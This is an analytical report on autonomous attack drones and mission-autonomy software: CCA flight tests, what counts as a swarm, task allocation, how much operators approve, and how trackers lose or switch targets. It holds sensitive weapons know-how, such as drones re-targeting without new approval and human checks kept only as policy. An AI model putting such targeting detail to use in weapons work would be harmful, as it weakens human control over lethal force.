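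In 2026, Shield AI flew several real attack drones with a real relay. Its partner was Destinus, a European company that is developing the Ruta cruise missile and tests the missile's software on a drone called Hornet. The companies had first put Hivemind on a single Hornet in Spain, which took under two months. They flew basic circuits before adding keep-in and keep-out zones.

For the Oklahoma flights, Shield AI fitted new radios and added a V-BAT, which carried sensors and relayed messages between the aircraft as part of a mesh network, as Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* reports. Hills soon block low-flying drones' signals to the ground, but an aircraft high above can reach both the drones and the operator. If the enemy shoots down or jams that relay, the low-flying drones may lose contact with the operator and one another at the same time.

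During the week of flights, Hivemind coordinated the Hornets' timing and formation so that they approached operator-defined targets from several directions in a synchronized attack. In another part of the trial, the V-BAT sent a Hornet a new target location. The Hornet's software planned a new low route that followed the terrain and accounted for new threats, without anyone editing a waypoint. The operator still decided whether to engage. Shield AI describes the same division of labour for LUCAS, an American attack drone for which the Pentagon has chosen Hivemind, according to ASDNews (2026).

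A third round, again in Spain, covered the whole sequence from planning at a ground station to a commanded dive onto a target the operator had designated.

The new route to the new target is good evidence that Hivemind differs from a waypoint autopilot, but weaker evidence that the Hornets acted as a swarm. They coordinated their arrival, but the new target came from outside the group, and *Powered by Hivemind* mentions no case in which one Hornet took over another's work. A salvo timed by an accurate clock could also have produced a coordinated arrival, though it couldn't have followed the target to a new place.

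Shield AI's case study doesn't give the number of Hornets, sorties, hits or failures. It describes the airspace as contested but doesn't mention any specific jammer or defences. The company concludes that, because Destinus builds its aircraft to a common design, the exercise "proved Hivemind can integrate onto Ruta". Installation on the Ruta missile was still only planned, so Hivemind on Ruta is graded "announced", while teaming among Hornets is graded "demonstrated".

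### Why the Air Force buys the software separately

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are a harder case. They are jets that carry air-to-air missiles, and the person commanding them may be flying a fighter at the same time and can't spare the attention to steer a second aircraft.

The Air Force separates flight autonomy from mission autonomy because they can change at different speeds. A new airframe takes years, while *Beyond the Airframe* (Bradley, 2026) argues that a software upgrade could take weeks. Bradley is a former F-16 pilot who now works for Shield AI. If one company sold the jet and its tactics as a package, the Air Force would have to wait for that company to improve the tactics or buy another jet. According to Army Recognition, the service wants to run the best algorithms on any compliant aircraft without depending on one maker's proprietary system.

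Hivemind connects to the aircraft through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a standard that defines how mission software and aircraft exchange commands and data. A-GRA makes the connection easier, but the software still has to be adapted to the aircraft. Installing Hivemind on the MQ-20 took twelve weeks, even with A-GRA, and installing it on the YFQ-44A, Anduril's Collaborative Combat Aircraft prototype, took several months of joint work. Both were first installations, and a later upgrade on the same jet could well be quicker.

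The separation also puts Anduril, which builds the YFQ-44A and supplies its flight autonomy, in competition with Shield AI to supply the mission autonomy for the same programme.

### How Hivemind and Lattice won their places

In *U.S. Air Force selects Anduril Lattice mission autonomy software*, Prus relays Anduril's own account of losing the first round. By early 2025, the company had done simulations, flights on substitute aircraft, and research on formation flying and tactics. But it needed to test faster, explain better why its software took particular actions, and make the software behave in a way that felt natural to military pilots. In mid-2025, Anduril learned that the Air Force had not chosen it for the next stage of prototyping.

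Anduril was already rebuilding the product at its own expense, and the loss led it to invest more. It hired engineers and former fighter pilots, expanded its simulations, and built tools for planning, monitoring and reviewing missions. This account deserves more trust than the usual announcement of a success, because a company has little reason to invent such a failure.

On 13 February, Shield AI announced that it had been selected after a competitive evaluation (Shield AI, 2026). The contract covered technology maturation and risk reduction, the stage at which the Air Force tests whether an idea works well enough to develop further.

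ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI* (2026) gives Anduril's account of a 24 February flight that used both companies' software. The YFQ-44A took off and flew to a designated point, where Hivemind took over and completed a series of test cards, which set out the manoeuvres to perform. Anduril then switched the aircraft in flight to its own Lattice for Mission Autonomy, which completed the same test points before the jet returned to land.

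Calibre Defence's *Anduril's YFQ-44A completes test flight with Hivemind from Shield AI* says the cards went beyond basic flight stability to represent the manoeuvres and logic of future missions. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) adds that Hivemind handled mid-mission updates and some "initial operational behaviors".

The two companies' announcements establish that both products could run on the aircraft and that the A-GRA connection allowed a change of software in the air. Using the same jet, flight and test points for both products made for a fair comparison, but neither announcement lists the points, how long each product took, or how closely each followed its orders.

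Lattice flew a more complex mission in March, and the Air Force then selected it for the next phase of the programme. Anduril said the contract would bring the software closer to production readiness. Shield AI (2026) reports that it received a production contract in June to implement behaviours in which several aircraft work together under human supervision. By then, General Atomics' YFQ-42A prototype had flown with a third product, Collins Aerospace's Sidekick, as General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) reports. The Air Force therefore has alternatives, which was its purpose in buying the software separately.

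### What a pilot can order a CCA to do

Crewed fighters first flew beside these aircraft in the summer of 2026 but did not command them. Newdick (2026), in *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, reported in September that Anduril was still working toward demonstrating true teaming between crewed and uncrewed jets.

In early October, an F-22 pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to a single YFQ-44A, whose software carried them out in dynamic manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The Air Force called the pilot an airborne "quarterback", after the American football player who calls the play but doesn't run every part of it.

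"High-level" could cover anything from "go to that point" to "intercept that aircraft". Judging by the earlier tests, the orders are probably to fly to a place, join a formation, patrol on a line, defend a position or avoid a zone. A ground operator can give orders at the same level, as one did for more than four hours with the YFQ-42A in February.

Pilots will delegate larger tasks only if they can predict what the aircraft will do. A pilot who doubts that a CCA will turn back at a boundary may direct it from point to point, which would lose most of the benefit of mission autonomy. This is why Anduril's trouble explaining its software mattered so much. The company now plans tests in which operational users directly oversee the flights.

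### Testing by December 2026

When Anduril announced the February flight, it said the next steps were detailed missions, weapons, flights with several aircraft, and integration with crewed fighters. By December, the programme had started work on all four.

The YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert after earlier flights with inert weapons, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. Stassis (2026) reported on 1 December, in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, that the YFQ-42A later fired the same type of missile from its internal weapons bay. The shots are evidence that a missile can leave the aircraft safely, but because both targets were digital, they are much weaker evidence that the aircraft can find and track an opponent trying to escape.

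Shield AI says the flight with several aircraft took place on 26 October (Comoglio, 2026, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*). Hivemind flew the CCAs in formation and carried out tactics against enemy aircraft beyond visual range, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026). Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights within visual range as routine for AI-enabled systems and combat at longer range as the next step. At longer range, an aircraft and its partners have to act on the same sensor tracks, which may be late or wrong.

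All of these results are graded "demonstrated", and each was a first step in a separate test. The F-22 pilot directed only one CCA, the formation flight used several, and the missiles went toward targets that existed only as data. The Air Force wants to combine these capabilities so that a fighter pilot can give a task to several armed aircraft, which then divide it among themselves while facing real opponents and jammed links. In September, it announced that it intended to have 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032 (Stassis, 2026, *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*).

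## How drones in a group divide the work

The US Air Force wants armed jets that can divide a task among themselves. In Ukraine, groups of small drones already do a modest version of this, and most people call them swarms. But people also use the word for hundreds of drones that only take off on the same night, so comparing products requires a stricter definition.

### A test for a swarm

A group of drones is a swarm if its members both exchange information during the mission and use it to reassign work after a loss or a change. If the drones share a target's position but keep to their original orders when one crashes, they are a network but not a swarm. If a drone without a radio detects that its target is already burning and flies on to another, it has adapted on its own, and the other drones get no information about its new target.

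Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) uses much the same test, but also requires the group to keep working under electronic warfare and to produce results repeatedly. These extra requirements measure how good a swarm is rather than whether a group counts as one, since a group that jamming breaks up after ten minutes was still a swarm until then.

Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer's chief executive, defines a swarm more narrowly, as a group in which every member knows everything about all the others and can make decisions without a leader or a single point of failure (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Drone warfare in Ukraine*). Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who heads electronic and cyber warfare for Ukraine's armed forces, defined swarming as AI-enabled software that coordinates several drones to strike a target without an operator's involvement (Rozouvan, *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*).

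Pavlenko's definition requires both coordination between drones and the absence of a person. In July 2026 he said swarming software exists but "is not combat proven yet", ten months after the Wall Street Journal described Swarmer's missions. His definition may explain part of the disagreement, because a mission in which an operator orders the strike would not meet it.

RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* prefers the term "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" for current technology and judges that Ukraine has not used swarms on any meaningful scale. The term is useful for describing how many people operate the drones, but it doesn't specify whether the drones coordinate with each other, since one person can command ten drones that never exchange messages.

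### Applying the test to hard cases

The Shahed is an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone that Russia builds in large numbers and flies into its targets. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* explains that its crew loads the route as a list of waypoints before a booster rocket launches it. Russia sends Shaheds by the hundred, mixes them with decoys, and varies their routes and altitudes so that defenders use interceptors even on drones that carry no warhead. A typical Shahed attack, however large, is a salvo because the drones don't coordinate their arrival. Pavlenko said they travel 200 kilometres and reach the target area at different times, which gives the defence time to react. Drones that coordinated could have slowed the leaders until the others caught up.

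Some Russian drones now carry radios that link them in a mesh network, where each can relay messages for the others. In RBC-Ukraine's *Expert reveals Russia's new 'smart' drone swarm tactics in attacks* (2026), the military expert Anatolii Khrapchynskyi says these links let the drones change route during an attack. That could meet the condition on exchanging information. But a person on the ground could be choosing the new routes and using the drones only to relay them, and Militarnyi found no public evidence of Shaheds redistributing targets after losses. Better evidence would be a drone that, without an order from the ground, took over the target of another that defenders had just shot down.

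Synchronised plans are harder to recognise. Suppose two drones are programmed to hit opposite ends of a bridge at four in the morning, with accurate clocks but no link to each other. If both arrive, a witness sees a coordinated attack. If one crashes on the way, the other still hits its own end, and the missing drone's end stays intact. You can't tell from a video of a successful attack whether the drones were a swarm, so the useful evidence comes from missions in which something went wrong.

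Operation Spiderweb is the best-known attack that people mistake for a swarm. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used 117 small quadcopters to attack Russian air bases thousands of kilometres from the territory it controls. Unsuspecting drivers hired by Ukrainian agents had trucked the drones close to the bases in wooden sheds. Operators then flew the drones remotely toward the parked bombers. If the signal lagged or failed, software trained on pictures of the bombers took over and steered the drone toward a weak point on the aircraft. Ukraine's security service claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, and conservative counts put the bombers destroyed at a dozen or more.

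Spiderweb was a very effective attack by many individual drones. Each could find a target without continuous steering, and the drones didn't need to exchange anything to do so. Scientific American treats this ability as the threshold between a swarm and a mass launch, but a single quadcopter with the same software would have it too. If two pilots had headed for the same bomber, they would have had to decide which one would attack it. Militarnyi credits the result to eighteen months of preparation, including the logistics, the deception and the timing.

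*Multi-drone control* (2026), from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes a more recent system in which an operator marks an area on a map and software calculates routes for a whole group so that the drones don't collide. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and steers each by hand in the last minutes. The Da Vinci Wolves battalion, which uses the system to carry supplies, doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry doesn't mention drones taking over one another's loads, so its account is evidence of shared route planning and a shared control screen, but not of a swarm.

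In two weapons trials, munitions exchanged information and divided the work in flight. In 2021 the US Air Force dropped four Small Diameter Bombs together, and the bombs communicated to assign targets among themselves. In April 2026 the Russian state arms company Rostec (2026) described a range trial in which a group of munitions circled over an area. The first to detect a target sent the data to the others, and an operator confirmed the target. Software set the order of attack and chose one drone to record the result. Rostec says one operator can control a group of ten. Neither account covers what happens when the group loses a member.

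The three-drone Swarmer mission meets both conditions if the company's description is accurate. The company told the Wall Street Journal, in a report that Ukrainska Pravda summarised, that the drones exchange data and adapt when, for example, a battery runs low. Ukraine's Arms Monitor also describes drones adjusting their roles when one of them fails. The officer who uses the software confirmed that the bombers work out the attack between themselves. Neither summary describes a specific mission in which one bomber went down and the other finished the first one's work.

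| Case | Do the drones exchange information? | Do they reassign work? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed mass attack | Some carry mesh radios | No public evidence | Salvo |
| Synchronized plans | No | No | Well-timed salvo |
| Operation Spiderweb | No | Only their pilots could | Many individual drones |
| Ukraine's multi-drone control | They share a control interface | Not reported | One operator with many drones |
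| US bombs, 2021 | Yes | They divided targets; no loss reported | Possible swarm |
| Rostec trial, 2026 | Yes | Software divided roles; no loss reported | Possible swarm |
| Three-drone Swarmer mission | Yes | Yes, by the company's account | Small swarm |

The last row covers only some of what Swarmer's customers do. In *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*, an AFP report published by eNCA, Alex Fink, who runs the company's American business, describes two ways of using the software. In one, operators select the targets and the drones carry out the strikes. In the other, the software brings several drones to an area and human pilots then carry out the attacks manually, much as in the ministry's system. We therefore can't tell from the company's total of more than 100,000 combat missions how many were swarm missions.

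### Swarmer's three layers

Swarmer licenses software to drone manufacturers rather than building its own drones for these missions, so the product has to work on aircraft with different motors, cameras and radios. Quartr's *Swarmer (SWMR) Registration Filing summary* (2026) lists three parts of the product, named Styx, Minas and Trident. The company had given them plainer names by the time of its June 2026 prospectus.

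| Original name | Later name | Job | Nearest part of Hivemind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Styx | Swarmer UI | Lets people plan missions, define targets and authorize force | Commander |
| Minas | Swarmer AI | Manages how the drones work together | Pilot |
| Trident | Swarmer OS | Runs on the drone and manages the data that passes between drones and operators | EdgeOS |

The descriptions of the jobs come mainly from DeepLearning.AI's *Drone Swarms Go to War*. Writers often use "Styx" for the whole system, which causes some confusion. For instance, Militarnyi says Styx distributes roles among the drones, but under the filing's labels that is Minas's job.

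In the trench mission, the operator draws the search zone in the top layer. The middle layer uses that zone to assign roles and decides which drone attacks when. The bottom layer carries the messages this requires. If the group really has no leader, as Kupriienko says, each drone must have its own copy of the decision software, because otherwise losing the one drone that carried it would stop the rest.

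The prospectus also describes how Swarmer combines rule-based software with learned modules. Programmers write rule-based software as explicit instructions, such as "never leave the zone". A learned module gets its behaviour from training on examples, which helps with judgments that are hard to write down, such as whether a dark shape under a tree is a vehicle. In Swarmer's design, the learned modules choose among limited options inside the rule-based software.

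For example, the rules might allow a bomber four actions at a given moment: attack, wait, pass the target to another drone, or fly home. A learned module would pick one. It might pick badly and attack when it should have waited, but it couldn't invent a fifth action. If the bomber had no bombs left, the rules could remove "attack" from the list before the module chose. (The four actions are an illustration, since the company's actual list isn't public.)

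This arrangement should make faults easier to trace. Kryzhanivska reports that, according to Kupriienko, Swarmer's testing aims to lower the error rate and find the root cause of every error so that it doesn't recur in battle. An engineer who knows which options were open and which one the module chose can at least tell whether the rules or the learned part failed. But the rules depend on accurate data. If a drone's position estimate is off by 300 metres, the drone can be outside the zone even when the software applies the zone rule correctly.

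### What the drones settle in a trench attack

In the trench mission that the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025, the two bombers decide between them when to drop their bombs and in which order. They have only two possible orders to choose from, plus the timing and the number of bombs each drops. Seven bombers would have 5,040 possible orders, so a method that works well for two could be too slow or clumsy for seven. Success in the usual two-bomber mission is therefore limited evidence about larger groups.

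Each drone finds its own way while keeping its distance from the others and avoiding collisions, so the group doesn't offer the enemy one large target. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, the drones can't dodge enemy fire. The group can respond only by giving the work of any drones it loses to those that are left. Kupriienko says that when one drone fails, the others may approach from different angles or divide up its tasks.

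The usual mission has only one reconnaissance drone, however, so a group can depend on the only aircraft with the right camera even if its software has no leader. If that drone crashes before it finds the trench, the bombers have no route to follow unless one of them can search. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Uses Autonomous Drone Swarm Against Russian Forces* describes fixed roles, with one drone to search and two to strike, and doesn't mention a bomber changing role.

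Ukrainian forces first used the software about a year earlier, to lay mines. Minelaying was probably an easier task to start with, because the ground to cover is known in advance and doesn't move. The drones only have to divide it and keep track of which parts are finished.

### From three drones to 690

Reported group sizes for Swarmer's software variously describe actual use, testing and design capacity. An unidentified officer said that his unit normally uses three drones and that others had used as many as eight. Kupriienko said the company had tested 25. The software is designed to manage up to 690.

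| Drones in the group | What the figure describes | Evidence grade |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The usual combat mission | Reported in combat by an officer |
| Up to 8 | The largest combat group reported | Reported in combat by an officer, about other units |
| 25 | The largest successful test | Demonstrated, by the company's account |
| 100 | A test in preparation in September 2025 | Announced |
| 690 | The design limit | Announced |

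Newer figures haven't changed this much. In spring 2026 Kupriienko still gave 690 drones as the limit and said such a swarm would consist of smaller groups with different jobs. He said Swarmer had spent the previous six to seven months preparing the software for small drones, starting with groups of ten or more FPV drones. Kryzhanivska's account of his interviews includes no result from the 100-drone test. In August, Militarnyi still described combat use as tactical and cited groups of three, eight or 25 drones as far too small to affect a whole campaign.

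Many drones can already be flown at once, so launching them isn't what explains the gap between eight and 690. According to RUSI, the United States launched about 100 small Perdix drones from a fighter jet in a 2016 demonstration, and light shows fly large numbers of drones on programmed paths. In combat, the drones also have to carry bombs, and when enemy fire destroys some of them, the rest have to coordinate a new plan while their radios are being jammed. A successful test with 100 drones would be more convincing if the testers removed ten of them without warning halfway through.

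Preparing the drones on the ground also takes time. OODA Loop's *The Robots Are Coming* (2024) reports that five engineers needed about 20 minutes to ready Swarmer's drones for a demonstration at a proving ground near Kyiv in April 2024. Swarmer may have shortened that time in the more than two years since, but a crew launching 100 drones still has to fit each one with a charged battery and a working radio.

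### An invented example of task allocation

Task allocation means calculating which drone does which job. Swarmer has not published its algorithm, so the following example is invented and shows only the general problem.

Three drones, A, B and C, have found a mortar and a truck, and the operator has approved attacks on both. Each target needs one drone. The software gives every pairing of drone and target a penalty score that rises with the distance to fly, the share of the battery used and the danger on the way.

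| Drone | Cost of attacking the mortar | Cost of attacking the truck |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 8 |
| C | 7 | 6 |

A simple program would start with the pairing that has the lowest score. It would send A to the mortar (2), which leaves C as the lowest-scoring drone for the truck (6), for a total of 8. A better program compares all six possible combinations. It sends A to the truck (3) instead of the mortar, A's lowest-scoring target, because sending B to the mortar (3) brings the group's total down to 6. C stays in reserve.

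Then B's battery runs low, and B turns for home. A switches to the mortar and C takes the truck, so all three drones change tasks. The new total is 2 plus 6, or 8, whereas sending C to the mortar in B's place would bring it to 10.

That answer is correct only if A has barely set off. If A has almost reached the truck, its cost might now be 1 for the truck and 5 for the mortar. A should then carry on and C should take the mortar, for a total cost of 8 rather than 11. The software must therefore keep recalculating from current positions. It also needs a penalty for switching, or small changes in the numbers could send the drones back and forth between targets until their batteries run out.

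A ground computer or one lead drone can collect all the costs, calculate the assignments and send them out. This is simple but fails if the enemy cuts off that computer or destroys that drone. Alternatively, every drone can run the same calculation, which works if they all have the same numbers. If C misses B's message about the battery, A switches to the mortar but C stays in reserve, and the truck drives away. If A misses the message instead, A and C both attack the truck and the mortar keeps firing.

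In an auction, another common method, each drone announces how much effort a job would take, and the lowest bid wins. The drones don't need complete information about one another, but they do need to receive each other's bids. Kupriienko's rejection of a leader suggests that Swarmer uses one of the shared methods, though he hasn't said which.

Swarmer's public descriptions give some of the factors that determine which drone takes a task. For the trench mission, the reported factors are distance, remaining battery and remaining bombs. Fink and Westlake (2026), writing from the company's side in *NATO Drones*, add the drone's chances of survival but don't give the weights. If survival counts for a lot, a well-armed bomber may hang back while the target escapes, and if it counts for little, the unit will run out of drones sooner. A commander short of aircraft would want to adjust that weight.

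The software can also change the plan based on the result of an attack. A commentator described to Forces News a pattern in which one drone attacks each target, the reconnaissance drone assesses the damage, and the software assigns more drones to any target that survives. In the invented example, C would wait for the first two attacks and then go to the surviving target. This uses fewer drones than sending two to each target at the start, but it depends on an accurate damage assessment. If the reconnaissance drone wrongly reports a mortar destroyed because of smoke, C will return without dropping its bombs.

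### What coordination costs

Drones have to exchange messages by radio to divide the work. Drones that share a channel have to take turns transmitting, or their signals interfere with each other. Each transmission also gives the enemy a chance to detect the group.

The number of transmissions can grow much faster than the group does. Suppose each drone sends one status report per round and every other drone repeats it once to reach members out of direct range. Three drones then make 9 transmissions per round, 8 make 64, 25 make 625, and 690 would make about 476,000. Requiring every drone to know everything about every other drone therefore takes many transmissions, which is why Kupriienko's 690 drones come in smaller groups. Engineers can avoid most of these transmissions by repeating messages only where necessary or by splitting the swarm into groups that exchange summaries.

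SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports that too much sharing between drones overloaded the network in Swarmer's early missions. The accounts don't describe what the drones were sending or how the company fixed the problem. The usual remedy is to send less data. For example, a drone can transmit a target's coordinates instead of a picture of it, or report its battery level only when the level would change the plan.

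*Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that by September 2025, the operator could transmit to the swarm only once per minute, as part of an effort to avoid enemy interference. This limit reduced traffic between the operator and the drones, but it didn't by itself relieve the network between the drones, where the overload had occurred. A new order might also have to wait up to a minute, while the drones continued with the old one.

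Better radios help too. In April 2026, Swarmer announced that it would integrate jam-resistant radios from the Ukrainian company HIMERA with its next generation of software. According to RUSI, many experts once thought it too difficult to launch groups of small drones from uncrewed vehicles because the drones' signals would interfere with each other, but signal-management software has since changed this.

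Whatever radio the drones use, the designer has to choose how often they update one another. Frequent updates keep the plan current but fill the channel and give the enemy more transmissions to detect. Rare updates leave the drones working from old information, so one may attack a target that another has already destroyed. If the links fail completely, the group behaves from then on like drones on synchronized plans.

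## What the operator still decides in a strike

Drones that lose their links can act only on the approval they already have, so the scope of that approval matters. Vendors commonly say that a human approves every strike. This is true both of an operator who marks one tank on a screen and watches the drone hit it, and of one who draws a box on a map and permits the drones to attack any tank they find there in the next hour.

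### Four things a person can approve

In the narrowest form of approval, the operator sees the target on camera, marks a point on its image and gives the order. The software then determines only how to steer and how to find that point again in each new image.

With a listed target, the operator approves a particular object, such as a bridge at known coordinates or a vehicle that a reconnaissance drone has already found. The attack drone may be a long way off, so the software can choose which drone goes, what route it takes and when it attacks. When the drone arrives, the software also has to match the listed object to what the camera shows, which is easy for a bridge but much harder for one truck in a convoy.

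The operator may instead approve an attack on any target of a certain kind inside an area, for example any rocket launcher in a wood before dark. The operator can do this even if nobody has seen a launcher there. The software classifies objects as launchers and, if it finds two, selects which one to attack.

The broadest approval covers a whole mission, including choices nobody can list beforehand. An operator might order an attack on a trench and leave the drones to determine which one bombs first, whether to attack again and when to stop.

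| What the person approves | What software may still choose | How long a person can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A point on a camera image | Steering, and how to keep hold of the point | Until the last seconds of the dive |
| A listed target | Also the route, the time, the drone, and which object matches the list | From launch until the last seconds of the dive |
| Any target of a kind in an area | Also which objects qualify and which to attack | The same, but the operator may not learn of the choice before the dive |
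| A mission with its later choices | Also the order of attacks and whether to repeat them | The same, and again between attacks |

The last column assumes that the product has an abort command, that the link still works, and that the operator has a reason to use the command. An operator who marked a particular tank can see that the drone is heading for a barn instead, but one who approved "any launcher in the wood" has nothing to compare the drone's path with until the drone reports what it has found.

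An operator can spot a tank unaided and mark it, or software can put a box around the tank and prompt the operator to accept or reject it. Either way, the operator approves one target, though in the second case they are checking a suggestion. A product's interface doesn't determine which kind of approval an army uses. Lattice's published strike order, for instance, has no field for approval.

### Five patches on a tank

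Nemyx, Auterion's software for coordinating drones from different manufacturers, has appeared in several public demonstrations. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, in a report translated by InternetUA, described watching an Auterion swarm attack a working 1984 British tank on a Maryland farm. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, had bought the tank online for a little over $100,000.

Five small quadcopters took off and formed a V. The lead drone's camera sent its picture to a handheld screen, where the operator zoomed in and selected five patches of pixels on a tank. The operator then lifted a red safety cover and pressed one button. Each drone locked onto its own patch, and the five flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the side of the tank one after another. The tank survived because the drones carried chalk charges.

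The operator saw the actual tank in the lead drone's image, marked where each of the five drones would strike it, and approved all five points at once. The other four drones saw the tank from slightly different positions, so besides steering, the software had to work out where each point lay in each drone's view. The article doesn't explain how it did this.

A reporter's eyewitness account is better evidence than a press release, and it firmly supports rating the attack as "demonstrated". But the drones had an easy target, a large vehicle in an open field, in good weather and with nobody shooting at them.

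The live-fire test at Camp Blanding had one operator and three drones armed with explosively formed penetrators, warheads that turn a metal plate into a fast slug that can pierce heavy armour. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026) says that the operator "authorized effects", which reads like approval of a list of three targets. It is unclear from this phrase whether the operator looked at each inflatable tank through a camera before giving permission or only confirmed three positions on a map.

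The accounts also differ on who ran the test. Auterion's release, reprinted in Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program* (2026), says service members conducted it, while Inside Unmanned Systems says they attended. If a soldier with ordinary training gave the orders, the test is better evidence that a unit could use the control screen.

In Munich in December 2025, Auterion flew eight short-range FPV munitions and two medium-range fixed-wing aircraft, from three manufacturers, as one group for government customers. Auterion (2025) says the group went through the whole sequence of finding a target, fixing its position and attacking it, with a coordinated final approach that used the drones' cameras. The fixed-wing aircraft did the reconnaissance, and the FPV drones attacked at low altitude. This makes the operator's approval harder to pass on than in Maryland. If an operator approves a vehicle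 in a picture taken from a high-flying plane, an FPV drone near the ground has to find the same vehicle from the side, with a different camera.

Meier said in Munich, "Software has to do the heavy lifting, while humans make the decisions." The statement mentions "human operators" but doesn't list their decisions. They could have chosen each target from the pictures, or approved a set of targets before take-off and then watched.

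Other descriptions of Auterion's technology differ on how much the operator decides. In September 2025, when it launched Nemyx with a video of a swarm attacking two tanks at once, Auterion (2025) said that its technology "rapidly identifies, prioritizes, and neutralizes multiple threats". Auterion's product page, *Introducing Nemyx*, also advertises "AI-guided targeting" and "autonomous multi-target engagement". But Army Recognition's *Auterion's AI swarm drone strike test signals the future battlefield* describes automatic guidance toward a target that the operator has selected.

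Meier told Bloomberg, as InternetUA relays it, that a human commander currently always checks the target the software has found and chosen before the drone may strike, but that the technology can already carry out the whole process without a person. He said that his company wants to be able to supply that capability if customers ask, and that whether to use it is a political decision. The human check in these products is therefore a rule that the customer keeps rather than a technical requirement.

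Meier also said that drones with Auterion's newest hardware, which includes a graphics processor, have made hundreds of strikes in Ukraine with automatic target recognition. If the vendor's claim is accurate, some of its users have already moved from marking targets themselves to confirming ones that software helped pick out.

### How terminal guidance follows a target and loses it

Auterion's launch statement and product page don't describe the tracker in its drones, but trackers that follow a patch of an image generally work similarly. When the operator selects a patch, the software stores it as a reference. In each new camera frame, it searches near the patch's last position for the area that looks most like the reference. It then measures how far that area is from the centre of the picture and steers the drone to reduce the distance. If the tank drives off, the patch moves across the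 picture and the drone turns to follow it.

The software doesn't need to recognise a tank to follow one, and it would follow a marked patch of hedge just as well. This makes the method quick and flexible, since a soldier can mark anything visible, but it also means the software can't detect a bad choice.

The operator's choice of aim point is less exact at long range. If a camera shows a one-metre-wide object 200 metres away as five pixels across, the side of a seven-metre tank spans 35 pixels. Divided into five patches, each patch is about seven pixels wide. Marking a spot five pixels off moves the aim by a metre, which could put it on the ground in front of the tank.

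The tank also looks different as the drone approaches. At 20 metres it is ten times as wide in the picture as it was at 200, and new details appear. A tracker that keeps its original reference will find less and less that resembles it. Most trackers therefore update the reference repeatedly, but each update can include a little of the background. An error of one centimetre per frame, always in the same direction, adds up to three metres after ten seconds at 30 frames per second. The drone would then hit one end of the tank instead of the middle, or pass just beside it, while the software still reported a good match.

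Smoke, dust, fog or a tree can completely hide the patch. In Maryland, the first drones to hit raised a reddish cloud over the side of the tank that the later ones were aiming at. The later drones still hit the tank, perhaps because they were close behind. If the drones had carried real explosives, the last one in the line might have had no patch left to follow.

A similar object nearby causes a worse problem than losing the target. If two trucks of the same model pass each other, the area that looks most like the reference may belong to the wrong truck, and the tracker then has a strong lock on a vehicle that nobody approved. The software can detect a lost target because the match score falls, but the score may stay as high as before when the tracker switches to a lookalike.

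Some drones add object recognition to reduce these errors. Software trained to recognize tanks can reject a patch of hedge and find the tank again after the smoke clears. It can still confuse one tank with another, and it adds new errors when it misjudges whether something is a tank.

### The Swedish drone that chose for itself

In January 2026, a small drone running software from the Swedish company Scaleout chose its own target at a test range in Karlskoga, Sweden. Amir (2026) brought the trial to wider notice in September in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, and pointed out that the trial relied on a map drawn by humans. According to InternetUA's summary of Amir's report, *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), people defined the mission and its limits and pressed a button to start. The drone spotted several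 objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. A pilot stood by but did not take over.

The people in charge had approved a type of target within an area. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes how the software made the remaining choices. A small image-recognition model on the drone detects missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles. It processes each image in about 30 milliseconds, during which a drone flying at 20 metres per second moves about 60 centimetres.

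The software then estimates each vehicle's position. It has no instrument to measure distance, so it compares the vehicle's apparent size with the real size of its type. With the camera from the tank example, a 12-metre launcher that spans 60 pixels must be 200 metres away. Errors in a single picture ranged from 0.5 to 5 per cent. The software got to within one or two metres of the true position by averaging many pictures, with more weight on the higher-confidence ones.

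But averaging can't correct a wrong identification. If the "launcher" is actually a six-metre truck, it is only 100 metres away, and the same error appears in every picture. Recognition errors therefore also cause position errors until the drone is close enough for its camera to guide it in.

A scoring formula continually ranks everything the drone has seen. If a higher-scoring vehicle comes into view during the mission, the drone can switch to it without further approval. An operator who approved a kind of target has permitted this switch, and would be wrong to assume that the drone will hit the particular vehicle it was heading for.

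If the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and keeps looking. It resumes the attack as soon as it detects the target again with enough confidence. Scaleout mentions a confidence threshold but no test for whether the detected vehicle is the original target. If the target was a launcher that has since left and another has parked in its place, the drone may attack the second one. That would be a mistake if the operator had approved an attack on only the first launcher, but not if the approval covered any launcher in the area.

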